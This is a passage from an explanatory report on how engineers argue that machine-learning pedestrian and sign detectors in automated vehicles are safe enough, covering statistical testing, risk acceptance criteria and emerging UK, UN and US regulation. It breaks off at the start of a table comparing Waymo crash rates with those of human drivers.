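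**Instability.** Small changes to an image can change the output drastically, even when a person can't see the difference. Fog, faulty pixels and deliberate attacks can all cause such changes. Developers need to show stability only against changes that could realistically occur, but Schwalbe and colleagues say that identifying all of these is still a challenge.

**Black-box nature.** Heatmaps are the standard tool for examining how a network reaches its output, although Schwalbe and colleagues consider them less expressive than rules extracted from the network. A heatmap can expose a problem, for example by highlighting a traffic light when the network is meant to detect a person. But even when it highlights the person, it shows only which pixels were important, not how the network used them. Few methods can extract rules from networks of the size now in use.

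Schwalbe and colleagues argue that tests and proofs alone cannot give enough confidence in a neural network. Good development practice cannot provide the rest, since there is little experience with such networks in automated driving. They want a safety case to combine tests and proofs with good development practice and safeguards in the rest of the car. For example, the car could brake gently when the network is unsure, or reject an output in which a pedestrian disappears while in plain view.

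Combining different kinds of evidence is sensible, but they may all miss the same cases. If nobody thought of wheelchair users, the training images, the subgroup tests and the rules about anatomy will probably all leave them out, and the three kinds of evidence would then agree but still be wrong about them.

### Whether a list can be complete

Even if developers have dealt with all four weaknesses convincingly, the detector is safe enough only if there is no fifth, and nobody knows how to prove that. The hazard argument in Holloway's small safety case relied on a similar assumption, but engineers have decades of accident records for pressure vessels and much less experience with neural networks.

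The published lists give some reason for doubt. Willers and colleagues listed nine items in 2020, and Schwalbe listed twelve in 2023. Not all of the additions were new discoveries. For example, Schwalbe and colleagues mentioned inefficiency in their 2020 paper but excluded it as a matter of hardware and implementation. That paper also concentrates on misdetections and sets aside pedestrians detected too late. A network could therefore satisfy all four branches of the argument and still be too slow to prevent a collision.

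Broad categories can make a list of failure sources look complete. "Performance" covers nearly any error a detector could make, so a new kind of error rarely needs a new category, but the label gives engineers little idea of what to test. More detailed categories, such as unreliable confidence values, are much more useful for planning tests, although a list of them is much less likely to be complete.

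The branches can also follow the stages of development, since every project has a specification, a training phase, tests and a period of use. This makes it easier to check that no stage is missing, but a team can still miss sources of failure within a stage. For example, it might include data collection as a branch but not consider whether the data covers fog.

### Neuron coverage and the missing threshold

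Even with a complete list of sources of failure, developers need to know when they have done enough about each one. Many measures of neural networks have no known relationship to the number of people a car will injure, so developers have no principled way to set a limit for them.

Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate, is a good example. A very small detector shows what can go wrong. Its only input is the average brightness b of an image, from 0 to 1, and it has two neurons:

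h₁ = max(0, b − 0.5)

h₂ = max(0, 0.5 − b)

The detector reports a pedestrian whenever h₁ is larger than h₂. One test image shows a pedestrian in sunshine (b = 0.8), and another shows an empty street at dusk (b = 0.2). The detector gets both right. The sunny image activates h₁ and the dusk image activates h₂, so neuron coverage is 100 per cent, even though the detector will miss every pedestrian at night.

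The score can also change even if the detector's behaviour stays the same. Suppose the developers add a third neuron, h₃ = max(0, b − 2), and change nothing else. No image can activate h₃, so coverage falls to 67 per cent and no further test can raise it. If they count a neuron as active only when its output exceeds 0.4, coverage falls to zero, because the two test images produce outputs of 0.3.

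In a large network, a varied set of images may well activate more neurons than a narrow one, so higher coverage could still be a rough sign of better testing. But to justify a threshold such as 80 per cent, developers would need evidence from many networks that tests above it reveal dangerous faults that tests below it miss. In 2021 researchers lacked both the practical experience and the data to call any particular level sufficient.

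Schwalbe and colleagues recommend a more demanding version that covers patterns of active neurons instead of single ones. This would distinguish more situations, but they acknowledge that the number of possible patterns is enormous and that nobody knows which of them correspond to real images. For example, 100 neurons that can each be on or off have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ patterns.

Schwalbe's 2023 slides set out three conditions for a method that produces evidence: it must in theory measure what is needed, people must know that it works, and they must apply it correctly. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) similarly requires concept validity, meaning that a measurement targets the concern it is supposed to address. Developers can calculate neuron coverage correctly, but they have not shown that it meets the first two conditions.

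Gauerhof's thesis notes that researchers usually judge a new method by whether it beats others on a benchmark. But the method with the best score may still not be good enough for a car, and one with a lower average score may be safe if it meets the safety requirements.

For some measures, engineers can derive a limit. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) does this for a network that draws boxes around objects, by arguing that a further piece of software, which corrects the network's output, is sufficient to achieve a stated safety goal. A simplified case shows how such an argument can work. Suppose that a detector's box has the right size but lies d pixels to one side of the true box, which is w pixels wide. The overlap between them, measured as intersection over union, is

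(w − d) / (w + d).

If the overlap is always at least 0.5, then d is at most w/3, so software that widens every box by a third of its width on each side will always cover the whole person. Here the threshold of 0.5 has a clear meaning, unlike any level of neuron coverage.

The proof does not cover a person the detector missed altogether, because there is no box to widen. It also requires a definition of safety precise enough to prove something about. The paper warns against finishing the argument, as engineers commonly do, by combining their confidence in each piece of evidence into one probability for the top claim. It recommends treating that number as a claim or an upper bound.

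*The missing link* (2021) addresses the threshold problem more generally, with an argument template that connects the performance of a perception component to the safety of the whole driving system. Where engineers can make this connection, they can set limits much as they derived the stop-sign requirements, from braking distances and tolerable numbers of misses. The threshold objection is therefore more serious for measures of a network's internals than for measures of its errors on the road.

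### Working with an incomplete list

Defenders of this form of argument can accept that a list of sources of failure may be incomplete and revise it as they learn more. Doctors practise medicine without a complete list of diseases, and a safety case can change after the product goes into use. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* recommends this kind of continuous refinement.

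Engineers can use a standard formula, the Good–Turing estimate, to estimate how much is missing from a list of triggering conditions. It divides the number of conditions seen exactly once by the total number of observations. Suppose engineers examine 2,000 missed pedestrians from trial drives, assign each miss to a triggering condition, and find 40 conditions that occurred only once. The probability that the next miss involves a condition not yet on the list is then about 40/2,000, or 2 per cent.

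This gives a rational basis for deciding whether to continue the search, provided that the trial drives resemble real use and someone notices each miss and classifies it properly. The estimate covers only how often new conditions will appear, so the missing 2 per cent could include the most dangerous ones.

Revision helps future passengers and pedestrians more than the first person to meet an unknown condition, so engineers also add monitors that detect problems while the car is driving. Burton, Hellert and colleagues likewise want developers to reduce the effects of a network's weaknesses during operation as well as design. Gauerhof's thesis presents two such monitors, neither of which needs a list of everything that could appear on the road. FACER detects kinds of noise that distort the camera image, and ReverseVAE detects images that differ from the training data.

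If a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000 and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the misses, the combined system misses one in 100,000. But developers can measure the 90 per cent only on failures they have examples of, and the monitor is most needed for failures they have no examples of. The network's own confidence is a poor guide to such failures because, as Willers and colleagues explain, common types of network can report arbitrarily high confidence for inputs far from their training data.

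A third reply is to use the list to measure confidence, as in eliminative induction. Engineers using this method write down every reason they can think of why a claim might be false, then try to rule these out one at a time. They express confidence as the number of doubts eliminated out of the number identified. A team that has dealt with six of the nine concerns in the 2020 list would report six out of nine. If it then adopted the longer list, it would report six out of twelve until it dealt with any of the three new items.

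The detector has not changed, but the lower score is reasonable because the team now knows of more ways in which it could be wrong. Under this approach, a newly found weakness is useful information, whereas it would refute an argument that claims to cover every weakness. Reviewers also get a specific list of assurance deficits to challenge.

The score is crude. It gives a labelling problem the same weight as a tendency to miss children, and a team could raise it by splitting one easily resolved doubt into five. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* cautions that numerical confidence scores depend on subjective judgement. Even a score of twelve out of twelve would not show how much risk remains, and a regulator would still have to decide whether that risk is low enough to allow the car on the road.

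## Organising the argument by acceptable risk

Some engineers start by asking how much risk may remain. The main branches of their safety argument are risk acceptance criteria, which are rules for deciding when the remaining risk is low enough.

### Four rules for acceptable risk

Kläs and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE explain their version with a driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Forklift drivers watch people's eyes, hands and movements, and drive on when somebody signals that they will wait. To work as flexibly, the vehicle needs a learned component that recognises when a person has noticed it and is giving way. The dangerous error is a false detection, in which the component wrongly reports that a person is giving way and the vehicle drives towards them.

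| Criterion | Rule | Consequence for the component |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Developers reduce the risk until a further reduction would cost disproportionately much | They must keep improving it, but have no fixed error rate to reach |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | A new system must not add significantly to the death rate of the group least likely to die of natural causes | A fixed and usually very low error rate |
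| *Globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), "overall at least as good" | A new technical system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones | The error rate of an existing automatic system, if there is one |
| Positive risk balance | The new system must cause less harm than what it replaces | An error rate below that of human drivers doing the same work |

ALARP comes from UK legislation and GAMAB from French railway law, according to *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) traces the positive risk balance to a German ethics commission, which made it a condition for licensing automated cars in 2017. GAMAB is of little use for many learned components, because developers often use machine learning for tasks that no earlier machine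 could do.

The criteria can produce very different targets for the same component. Suppose that a regulator applying MEM lets the factory vehicle add at most one death per 100,000 workers a year. Each worker crosses its path 50 times a day on 220 days a year without giving way, and one false detection in 1,000 is fatal. The permitted rate of false detections is then

10⁻⁵ / (11,000 × 10⁻³) ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁷,

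or about one in 1.1 million cases. If human drivers misread people once in 10,000 cases, and their errors do as much harm, a positive risk balance allows a rate about a hundred times higher.

However, figures for human performance are often missing. In a case study of an underwater inspection vehicle, the reliability paper aims to base the safety target on how well human divers and remote operators perform, but warns that a lack of data could prevent this. It urges the industry to start collecting the data.

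Under ALARP, developers weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a better camera would prevent 0.05 serious injuries over the life of a fleet, society values preventing one such injury at £2 million, and the regulator expects companies to spend up to three times the benefit. The company must buy the camera if it costs less than £300,000. If the price was £400,000 last year and is £250,000 now, last year's ALARP claim no longer holds, even though the vehicle is the same.

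### A fixed target and a duty to improve

In 2021, Kläs and colleagues proposed an argument that splits into two branches directly below the claim that the component is sufficiently safe. For the factory vehicle, the numerical branch is the claim, at a stated level of confidence, that the component falsely detects a signal in at most one in N cases. The other branch is the ALARP claim.

The argument needs both branches. A state-of-the-art traffic sign recogniser might misread one stop sign in 200, and its developers might have no affordable way to improve it, but a car that relied on it alone would regularly ignore other people's right of way. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, a follow-up by the same group, points out that when people have always accepted a minor danger, even an unreliable warning may be better than none,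 so the numerical target for a warning device could be very lenient. The ALARP branch still requires the developers to make the device as good as they reasonably can.

Kläs and colleagues assign the phases of development to the two branches:

| Phase | Work that supports the numerical target | Work that supports ALARP |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Engineers derive the target and define the conditions of use | They set the limits within which later phases work |
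| Construction | None | Developers train and tune the model as long as it improves appreciably |
| Analysis | None | They look for weaknesses and feed the findings back into construction |
| Testing | Testers measure the finished model on unseen data | None |
| Operation | Engineers check that the conditions of use still match the specification | They collect data for improvements, and detect uncertain situations so that the vehicle can respond |

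With this division, developers largely avoid having to justify thresholds such as 80 per cent neuron coverage. Instead, they track what each measure achieves for the effort it takes, and stop when further effort brings little improvement. But this shows only that one method has stopped producing much improvement. A search among small networks can level off even though a second camera would have halved the errors. Kläs and colleagues accept that critics could attack an ALARP claim because engineers do not yet know enough about which measures work best together.

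The numerical branch covers errors that a list of weaknesses can miss, because testers draw cases at random from real use and count every false detection, whatever its cause. If the component mistakes people scratching their heads for people waving it on, those errors enter the total even if nobody anticipated them.

### How many cases without a failure

Let u be the highest acceptable rate of false detections. If the component's true rate were exactly u, it would pass n independent cases without a failure with probability (1 − u)ⁿ. For a confidence level cl, this probability must be at most 1 − cl, which gives

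n ≥ ln(1 − cl) / ln(1 − u).

The table shows the number of cases for u = 1/10,000. Every case must involve a person who is not giving way, since a false detection is impossible otherwise.

| Confidence | Cases needed with no failure | Cases needed if the rules allow one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 99.99% | 92,099 | about 117,600 |

At 95 per cent confidence, an unacceptable component has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. Raising the confidence to 99.99 per cent reduces that chance to at most one in 10,000 and requires only about three times as many cases. A stricter target u also requires more cases, in proportion to 1/u. The MEM target of one in 1.1 million would require about 3.3 million cases at 95 per cent confidence.

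Good components can also fail the test. A component that makes one false detection in 100,000 cases is ten times better than the target requires, but it has a 60 per cent chance of making at least one error in 92,099 cases. Developers therefore have to aim for an error rate well below the target, or plan a larger test that permits a few failures. They have to choose the permitted number before they see the results.

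### What breaks the result

As with the bound on a runway detector's error rate, the test cases must be independent and represent real use. They must also not have been used to build the component. IEC 61508 sets similar conditions for statistical tests of conventional software, and also requires that testers have an adequate way to detect failures.

**Dependent cases.** Frames of the same person, like images from the same landing, may count for little more than one case. If the 29,956 cases are video frames, with a hundred for each person, they show only about 300 people, and 300 people without a failure support a limit of about one in 100. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) builds the assessor's doubts about independence into the calculation and derives conservative bounds on the probability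 of failure after tests without failures. The assessor still has to justify how strong those doubts should be.

Developers who retrain the component on the cases it failed need new cases for the next test. Even with new cases, repeated attempts make it more likely that an unacceptable version will pass. If 20 unacceptable versions each have a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will pass. Testing at 99.99 per cent confidence instead of 95 per cent reduces this to 0.2 per cent, which is a good reason to choose the higher level.

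Retraining can alter any of the component's answers, so developers need a new test after every update. The two branches of the argument therefore conflict. Under ALARP, developers should use data from operation to keep improving the model, but each improvement invalidates the evidence that the model meets its target.

A change in the conditions of use can push a component's error rate above its target. Suppose that the target is at most one false detection in 10,000 cases, and that the component makes false detections only in glare, in one of every 200 such cases. In a factory where 1 per cent of cases involve glare, its overall rate is one in 20,000, which meets the target. In a factory with large windows, where 20 per cent of cases involve glare, the rate is one in 1,000, ten times the target.

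A monitor can help with changing conditions. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, propose one for automated parking that continually updates its confidence in the object detector according to the light, rain and fog. Engineers would also have to check the monitor's limits, because one rule that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance derived from simulations accepts fast driving in heavy rain if visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres, and another rejects it if visibility is better.

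### Monitors, borders and wrong labels

A single test leaves out many factors that affect safety in use, and the 2022 follow-up adds some of them to the calculation. Its example is a component that recognises stop signs on German roads. The probability that the component misses a sign without giving a warning must be below 0.002, at 99.99 per cent confidence. In a test on 100,000 images of stop signs, it must therefore miss fewer than 149. A rate of 0.002 would correspond to 200 misses, but the limit is set lower to reach the required confidence.

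The full calculation limits the probability p of an unsafe result:

p ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o(1 − g)

Here t is the upper bound that testing puts on the miss rate, and o is the share of use outside the intended conditions, for example after the car has crossed into France. The component's monitor catches at least a share d of the misses, and a further check catches a share g of the use outside the intended conditions. Nobody can test everything outside those conditions, so the calculation assumes the component always fails there.

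| Included in the calculation | Highest permitted t | With 0.1% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test result only | 0.0020 | 0.0010 |
| 0.05% of use outside Germany or otherwise out of scope | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
| A monitor that catches at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 | 0.0011 |
| A location check that catches 49.5% of out-of-scope use | 0.0025 | 0.0015 |

Each row keeps the factors from the rows above it. The monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses, and the 30 per cent is a cautious lower bound based on that result. The location check receives numerical credit because engineers can estimate how often cars leave Germany and how reliably satellite positioning detects this. Kläs and colleagues also recommend more advanced detectors of unfamiliar input, but give them no numerical credit because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar inputs.

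Wrong labels can hide misses, and the calculation assumes that every wrong label hides one. If one label in 1,000 is wrong, the test on 100,000 images permits fewer than 64 misses instead of fewer than 149. The factory vehicle's target is one false detection in 10,000 cases. With the same share of wrong labels, possible labelling errors alone would be ten times the target, and no number of test cases could show that the component meets it. The vehicle's labels are also harder to get right, because somebody watching a video has to judge whether a stranger meant to give way.

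The share of use outside the intended conditions is partly an expert estimate, so the 99.99 per cent does not have the same statistical basis for every term. Suppose engineers think there is a 5 per cent chance that their test cases do not represent real use. Raising the test's confidence from 99 to 99.99 per cent then does little to make the whole claim more certain. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) presents a method for assessing probabilistic confidence in an entire assurance case, based on how its claims break down into smaller ones. Such a method could at least show that doubt about the test cases now matters more than sample size.

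### Failure rates weighted by use

In the glare example, the component's overall failure rate depended on how often each condition occurred. The reliability paper applies the same idea to classifiers in general. Its authors divide the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i they estimate Opᵢ, the probability that an input in real use falls into it, and λᵢ, the share of inputs in the cell that the model gets wrong. The values of Opᵢ make up the operational profile. The probability that the model misclassifies a random input is

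λ = Σ Opᵢ · λᵢ.

Each cell must be small enough that all inputs in it should have the same label. The cell size is based on the shortest distance between recorded examples with different labels. The operational profile is estimated by smoothing over the recorded examples, and the local failure rates by testing the model on random inputs from each cell.

They first tried this on artificial data, in which each input is a point in a square:

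| Data | Error on test data | Plain average over cells | Average weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse training data | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense training data | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the main example, the errors lie near the boundary between the two classes, where inputs are also most common. Weighting inputs by how often they occur in use therefore raises the estimate by nearly two thirds.

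The weighted estimates are all lower than the error on test data, by a factor of almost ten in the sparse case. This should worry a safety assessor, because the test error is already a direct estimate of the same quantity if the test data represent real use. One likely reason is that, in cells with no recorded examples, the weighted estimates use the model's own most frequent answer as the correct label. A model that is wrong throughout such a cell therefore counts as perfect in it.

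The published upper bounds also look doubtful. For the main example, the paper gives a variance of 0.000004 and a bound of 0.4899 per cent at 97.5 per cent confidence. The paper's formula uses the square root of the variance, which should give a bound of about 0.88 per cent. Either the variance column contains standard deviations, or the bounds are too low.

Images have too many possible cells to check them all. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, each image was therefore compressed to 8 or 16 numbers, the operational profile was estimated from those numbers, and a sample of cells was tested. The plain average for ordinary networks was worse than their test error, because small changes to the images caused errors that the usual test did not reveal.

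Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to mislead it, lowered the estimated failure rate for both collections, even though the test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 8.5 to 16.3 per cent. Whether the retrained network would be more reliable in practice depends on how often such alterations occur in use. The method for estimating the failure rate assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely.

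The same training helped in a simulation of the underwater vehicle, which had to recognise six objects such as a pipe and an oil barrel. It was less successful on a real ground robot that recognised five kinds of traffic sign, where the network's average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. The reliability estimate showed that adversarial training can do more harm than good when it reduces accuracy that much.

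The method rests on seven stated assumptions. The most important in practice is that the recorded data reflect how often each kind of input occurs. The authors acknowledge that this may be false, because developers usually collect balanced training data so that the model learns every class. A data set that meets AMLAS's balance requirement could therefore give a misleading operational profile, so developers would need a separate record of real use.

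### Which human driver

A positive risk balance needs a human baseline, and for road vehicles the choice of baseline can change the target severalfold. In US figures that Koopman (2024) presents, a 60-year-old driver is about 3.5 times safer than a 16-year-old, and deaths per mile vary by a factor of 3.4 between states. Drink or drugs play a part in 28 per cent of deaths. Because the average crash rate includes impaired drivers, an automated vehicle that matches it crashes more often than a sober driver and less often than a drunk one (Goodall, 2021).

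A comparison with human drivers also depends on which cars they drive. Koopman and Widen, an engineer and a law professor, describe a hypothetical fleet that has 10 per cent fewer deaths than average even though its computer driver is worse than a person driving the same car. The reduction comes entirely from automatic emergency braking, which all the fleet's cars have and many older cars lack. They call this a risk subsidy, and cite an analysis in which early users of one automation feature had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than with it off.

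Even with an agreed baseline, deaths are too rare to give quick evidence of safety. There were 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles on US roads in 2019, so Koopman (2023) would expect none in a test of ten million miles. A fleet of average human drivers would complete that test without a death about nine times out of ten. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated fleet is no worse than average, its operator would need about 270 million miles without a death, all with the same software. The failures would also have to be independent, but a faulty update or a power cut that disables traffic lights can affect hundreds of identical computer drivers at once.

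### What an average hides

Suppose that the factory vehicle's component may make one false detection in 1,000 cases. Workers on crutches account for 0.5 per cent of cases, and in 10 per cent of these the component mistakes the movement of a crutch for a signal to drive on. The contribution to the average is

0.005 × 0.10 = 0.0005,

which is only half of the permitted total. The component meets its target as long as it errs in fewer than about one in 2,000 of all other cases. Workers on crutches then face at least 200 times the risk of their colleagues each time they cross the vehicle's path.

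The ALARP branch offers some protection here. In a test of 100,000 cases, about 50 false detections would involve crutches, and anyone who looked through the failures would probably notice, although the numerical branch gives nobody a reason to look. Collecting more images of people on crutches is cheap, so it would be hard to argue that doing so is not reasonably practicable.

Koopman and Widen argue that average risk is a poor measure of acceptable safety. In one of their examples, automated cars halve road deaths, but everyone the cars harm is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90 per cent, but all the remaining ones happen because automated cars roll through stop signs. They expect the public to reject both outcomes despite the lives saved. They add that the law does not excuse a person's homicide because that person has saved 1,000 lives.

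They regard a positive risk balance as necessary but insufficient. One of their further conditions is that automated vehicles must not transfer risk onto vulnerable or disadvantaged groups, even if total harm falls. This suggests that a defender of risk-based arguments can reply that acceptable risk does not have to mean acceptable average risk. Engineers can give each group its own risk limit and its own branch of the argument.

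That reply would deal with the case of people on crutches. To show at 95 per cent confidence that the component errs in at most one in 1,000 cases with this group, testers need 2,995 such cases without a failure. A random sample would need about 600,000 cases to include that many, so testers would have to recruit people on crutches. If they want 95 per cent confidence in the results for 20 groups together, a simple correction raises the number to 5,989 cases per group.

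Setting a risk limit for each group brings back the problem of incomplete lists, because engineers can set limits only for the groups they have thought of. Groups also overlap. Ten characteristics that a person either has or lacks, such as using crutches or wearing dark clothing, produce 1,024 combinations, and most will be too rare to test separately. Each limit also needs a baseline. If the rule is that nobody should be worse off than with human drivers, setting the limit for people on crutches requires knowing how often human drivers endanger them.

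Rolling through stop signs is a different kind of problem because it concerns what the car does, not whom it harms. Koopman and Widen want such negligent driving to be vanishingly rare, whatever the total number of deaths. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls for a broader definition of safety because current terminology emphasises reducing the risk from hazards that engineers have already identified. Koopman (2025) describes the alternative as satisfying several constraints instead of optimising risk. A ban on rolling through stop signs is one such constraint. It is also an ordinary requirement, which engineers can test without estimating how many lives it saves.

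## What road-vehicle and machinery rules ask for

A car can obey every specific rule, such as a ban on rolling through stop signs, and still drive dangerously, so regulators also need a way to judge the remaining risk. Nolte and colleagues describe two ways to make the law on automated driving more concrete. Legislators can give manufacturers metrics and checklists for proving that a system is safe enough, or define "safety" and "risk" precisely. Recent rules for automated cars contain few numerical metrics and rely mostly on the manufacturer's argument and someone's judgement of that argument.

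The United States still relies on fixed standards at the federal level. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards, which do not explicitly address fully driverless systems. A developer can therefore meet every federal standard without federal approval of how the car drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall later if a defect creates an unreasonable risk. The states grant permission to operate, and their rules differ.

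### UL 4600 and its prompts

UL 4600 is a voluntary US standard for autonomous products, mainly road vehicles. Koopman, the critic of average risk, was the main author of its first draft. The standard requires a safety case and lists topics, called prompts, for the case to address. Some prompts are mandatory, but developers can skip others if they justify doing so.

Suppose developers are responding to a UL 4600 prompt about how their vehicles cope with wheelchair users. One might give test results for that group, another might cite a lidar that detects any obstacle, and a third might keep the vehicle on roads closed to pedestrians. The standard sets no miss rate that any of them must achieve. According to Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025), in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications*, it is meant to ensure that developers consider safety thoroughly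 enough and that the safety case is "reasonably complete and well formed". Developers can include work done under ISO 26262 or ISO 21448.

The prompts help with incomplete lists because they let a new developer learn from others' mistakes. They cannot cover a hazard that nobody has met, so UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which check during use whether the claims in the safety case still hold. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a person detector whose indicator raises an alarm after five missed frames in a row.

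Such an indicator can test an assumption that is hard to check before release. If a detector misses 5 per cent of frames and its errors are independent, the probability that it misses any given five frames in a row is about 3 in 10 million. At 30 frames per second, that would happen about once in 30 hours of video with a person in view. If the indicator records five misses in a row every few minutes, the errors are not independent, and any claim that relied on their independence fails.

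A developer can address every prompt in UL 4600 and still have an unsafe vehicle, for example if accurately reported test results show that it fails to detect people too often. The standard leaves the release decision to others, so a regulator or the company's own managers could reject the vehicle without contradicting it.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted a UN Regulation and a Global Technical Regulation for automated driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it and is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation is a non-binding template for a wider group that includes the United States and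 China. Both cover systems that do all of the driving in some conditions, even if a person has to take over in others.

The UN Regulation is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that it was expected to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will enter into force at the end of January 2027 as Regulation No. 185.

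The safety case is the centre of the new rules. The law firm Sidley described the draft of the Global Technical Regulation in March, in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The manufacturer has to use claims, arguments and evidence to show that:

- it has defined the system's safety objectives
- it has identified the hazards and reduced them
- it has validated the system well enough for the conditions in which it is meant to drive
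- the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, show that its simulations and other tests are credible, record safety data in the vehicle, and report serious events after launch.

The rules' requirements for driving are qualitative. One, for example, is that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", where ADS stands for automated driving system. Sidley found no numerical performance requirements in the draft. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* confirms that the drafters relied less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposed a more mechanical alternative, which was to score the outcomes of sampled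 scenarios and compare the likelihood and severity of failures with criteria for tolerable risk.

Even qualitative rules need definitions, and these can be hard to settle. In May 2026 the organisation Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question.

The manufacturer must also show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records guidance proposed by the United Kingdom under which manufacturers would explain how they apply this standard. They could compare the system with a model of a reference driver or with the behaviour expected of a careful driver.

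The choice can decide whether a system passes. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h past a row of parked vehicles when a child steps out 25 metres ahead. A reference driver who brakes after one second, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop and hits the child at about 22 km/h. If the comparison starts when the child appears, a system that does the same is as good as the reference driver. But a careful driver might already have slowed to 40 km/h for the parked vehicles, and would then have stopped in about 20 metres, so the system fails if the comparison includes how it drove before the child appeared.

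An authority can refuse a system even if its manufacturer has submitted every required document and run every planned test, because the authority reviews the argument itself. Sidley notes that the authority may also demand demonstrations, audits or further tests. The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles already combine the two approaches. They contain performance requirements and tests, but because the systems are so complex, manufacturers must also document that there is no unreasonable risk.

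Some details remain open, and a working group will meet in The Hague in December 2026 to discuss topics including the safety case provisions and how to assess a system against a competent and careful driver. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, cautions in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* that the rules are a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

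### The British standard

Before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Scottish Law Commission and the Law Commission of England and Wales consulted on three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a human driver who does not cause accidents through their own fault, or safer than the average human driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

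The Act requires the government to write a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The second aim resembles a positive risk balance, but applies to the roads as a whole.

A vehicle can achieve either aim without the other. Automated taxis that mostly replace drunk drivers could make the roads safer even if they drive worse than a careful person. Conversely, suppose careful drivers crash 30 per cent less often per mile than average, and automated taxis match them. If the taxis are so cheap that people travel twice as far in them as they used to drive, there will be 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as many crashes as before.

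To authorise a vehicle, the government must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. These are judgements about risk, so a developer could meet every technical requirement and still be refused authorisation. When it decides, the government must have particular regard to the safety principles.

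Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform Britain's technical approval of vehicles, with authorisation under the Act in addition to that approval. In July 2026 the detailed legislation and guidance on authorisation were still to come.

### How Waymo releases its software

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis, decides whether a system is ready. It groups the company's methods into three layers: the hardware, the driving behaviour and the operation of the service. Waymo decides again when it upgrades the software, changes the vehicle or moves into different conditions. It approves the change if it finds no unreasonable risk, and otherwise delays it until engineers have dealt with the critical problems.

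The clearest numerical criteria are for driving behaviour. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a test of how the system responds when another road user creates a sudden danger, for example by pulling out in front of it. It has these steps:

1. Engineers assemble a set of specific scenarios for the planned area of operation, using human crash data, records from test driving and expert knowledge.
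2. They run the candidate software through every scenario in simulation.
3. They score each run for whether a collision occurs and for the risk of serious injury.
4. They add up the scores and compare them with acceptance criteria based on a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger.

This baseline is stricter than the average driver. However, the scores are totals over many scenarios, so a new version's total would improve even if it avoided 30 more rear-end collisions than the last one but hit cyclists in ten scenarios that the last one handled safely. The engineers carry out further analyses to help interpret the totals.

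Other parts of the decision rely more on engineering judgement. For instance, before a car drives with nobody in it to take over, Waymo analyses how the car would respond to a system failure. Waymo also compares the results of different methods and may change the planned scope or scale of its service in response. Like the UN approach, this process uses numerical tests within a broader judgement about unreasonable risk, but the developer is judging its own product.

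### Crash rates on the road

Once the taxis are in service, researchers can compare their crashes with those of human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarise the main comparisons:

| Evidence | Driverless miles | Compared with | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
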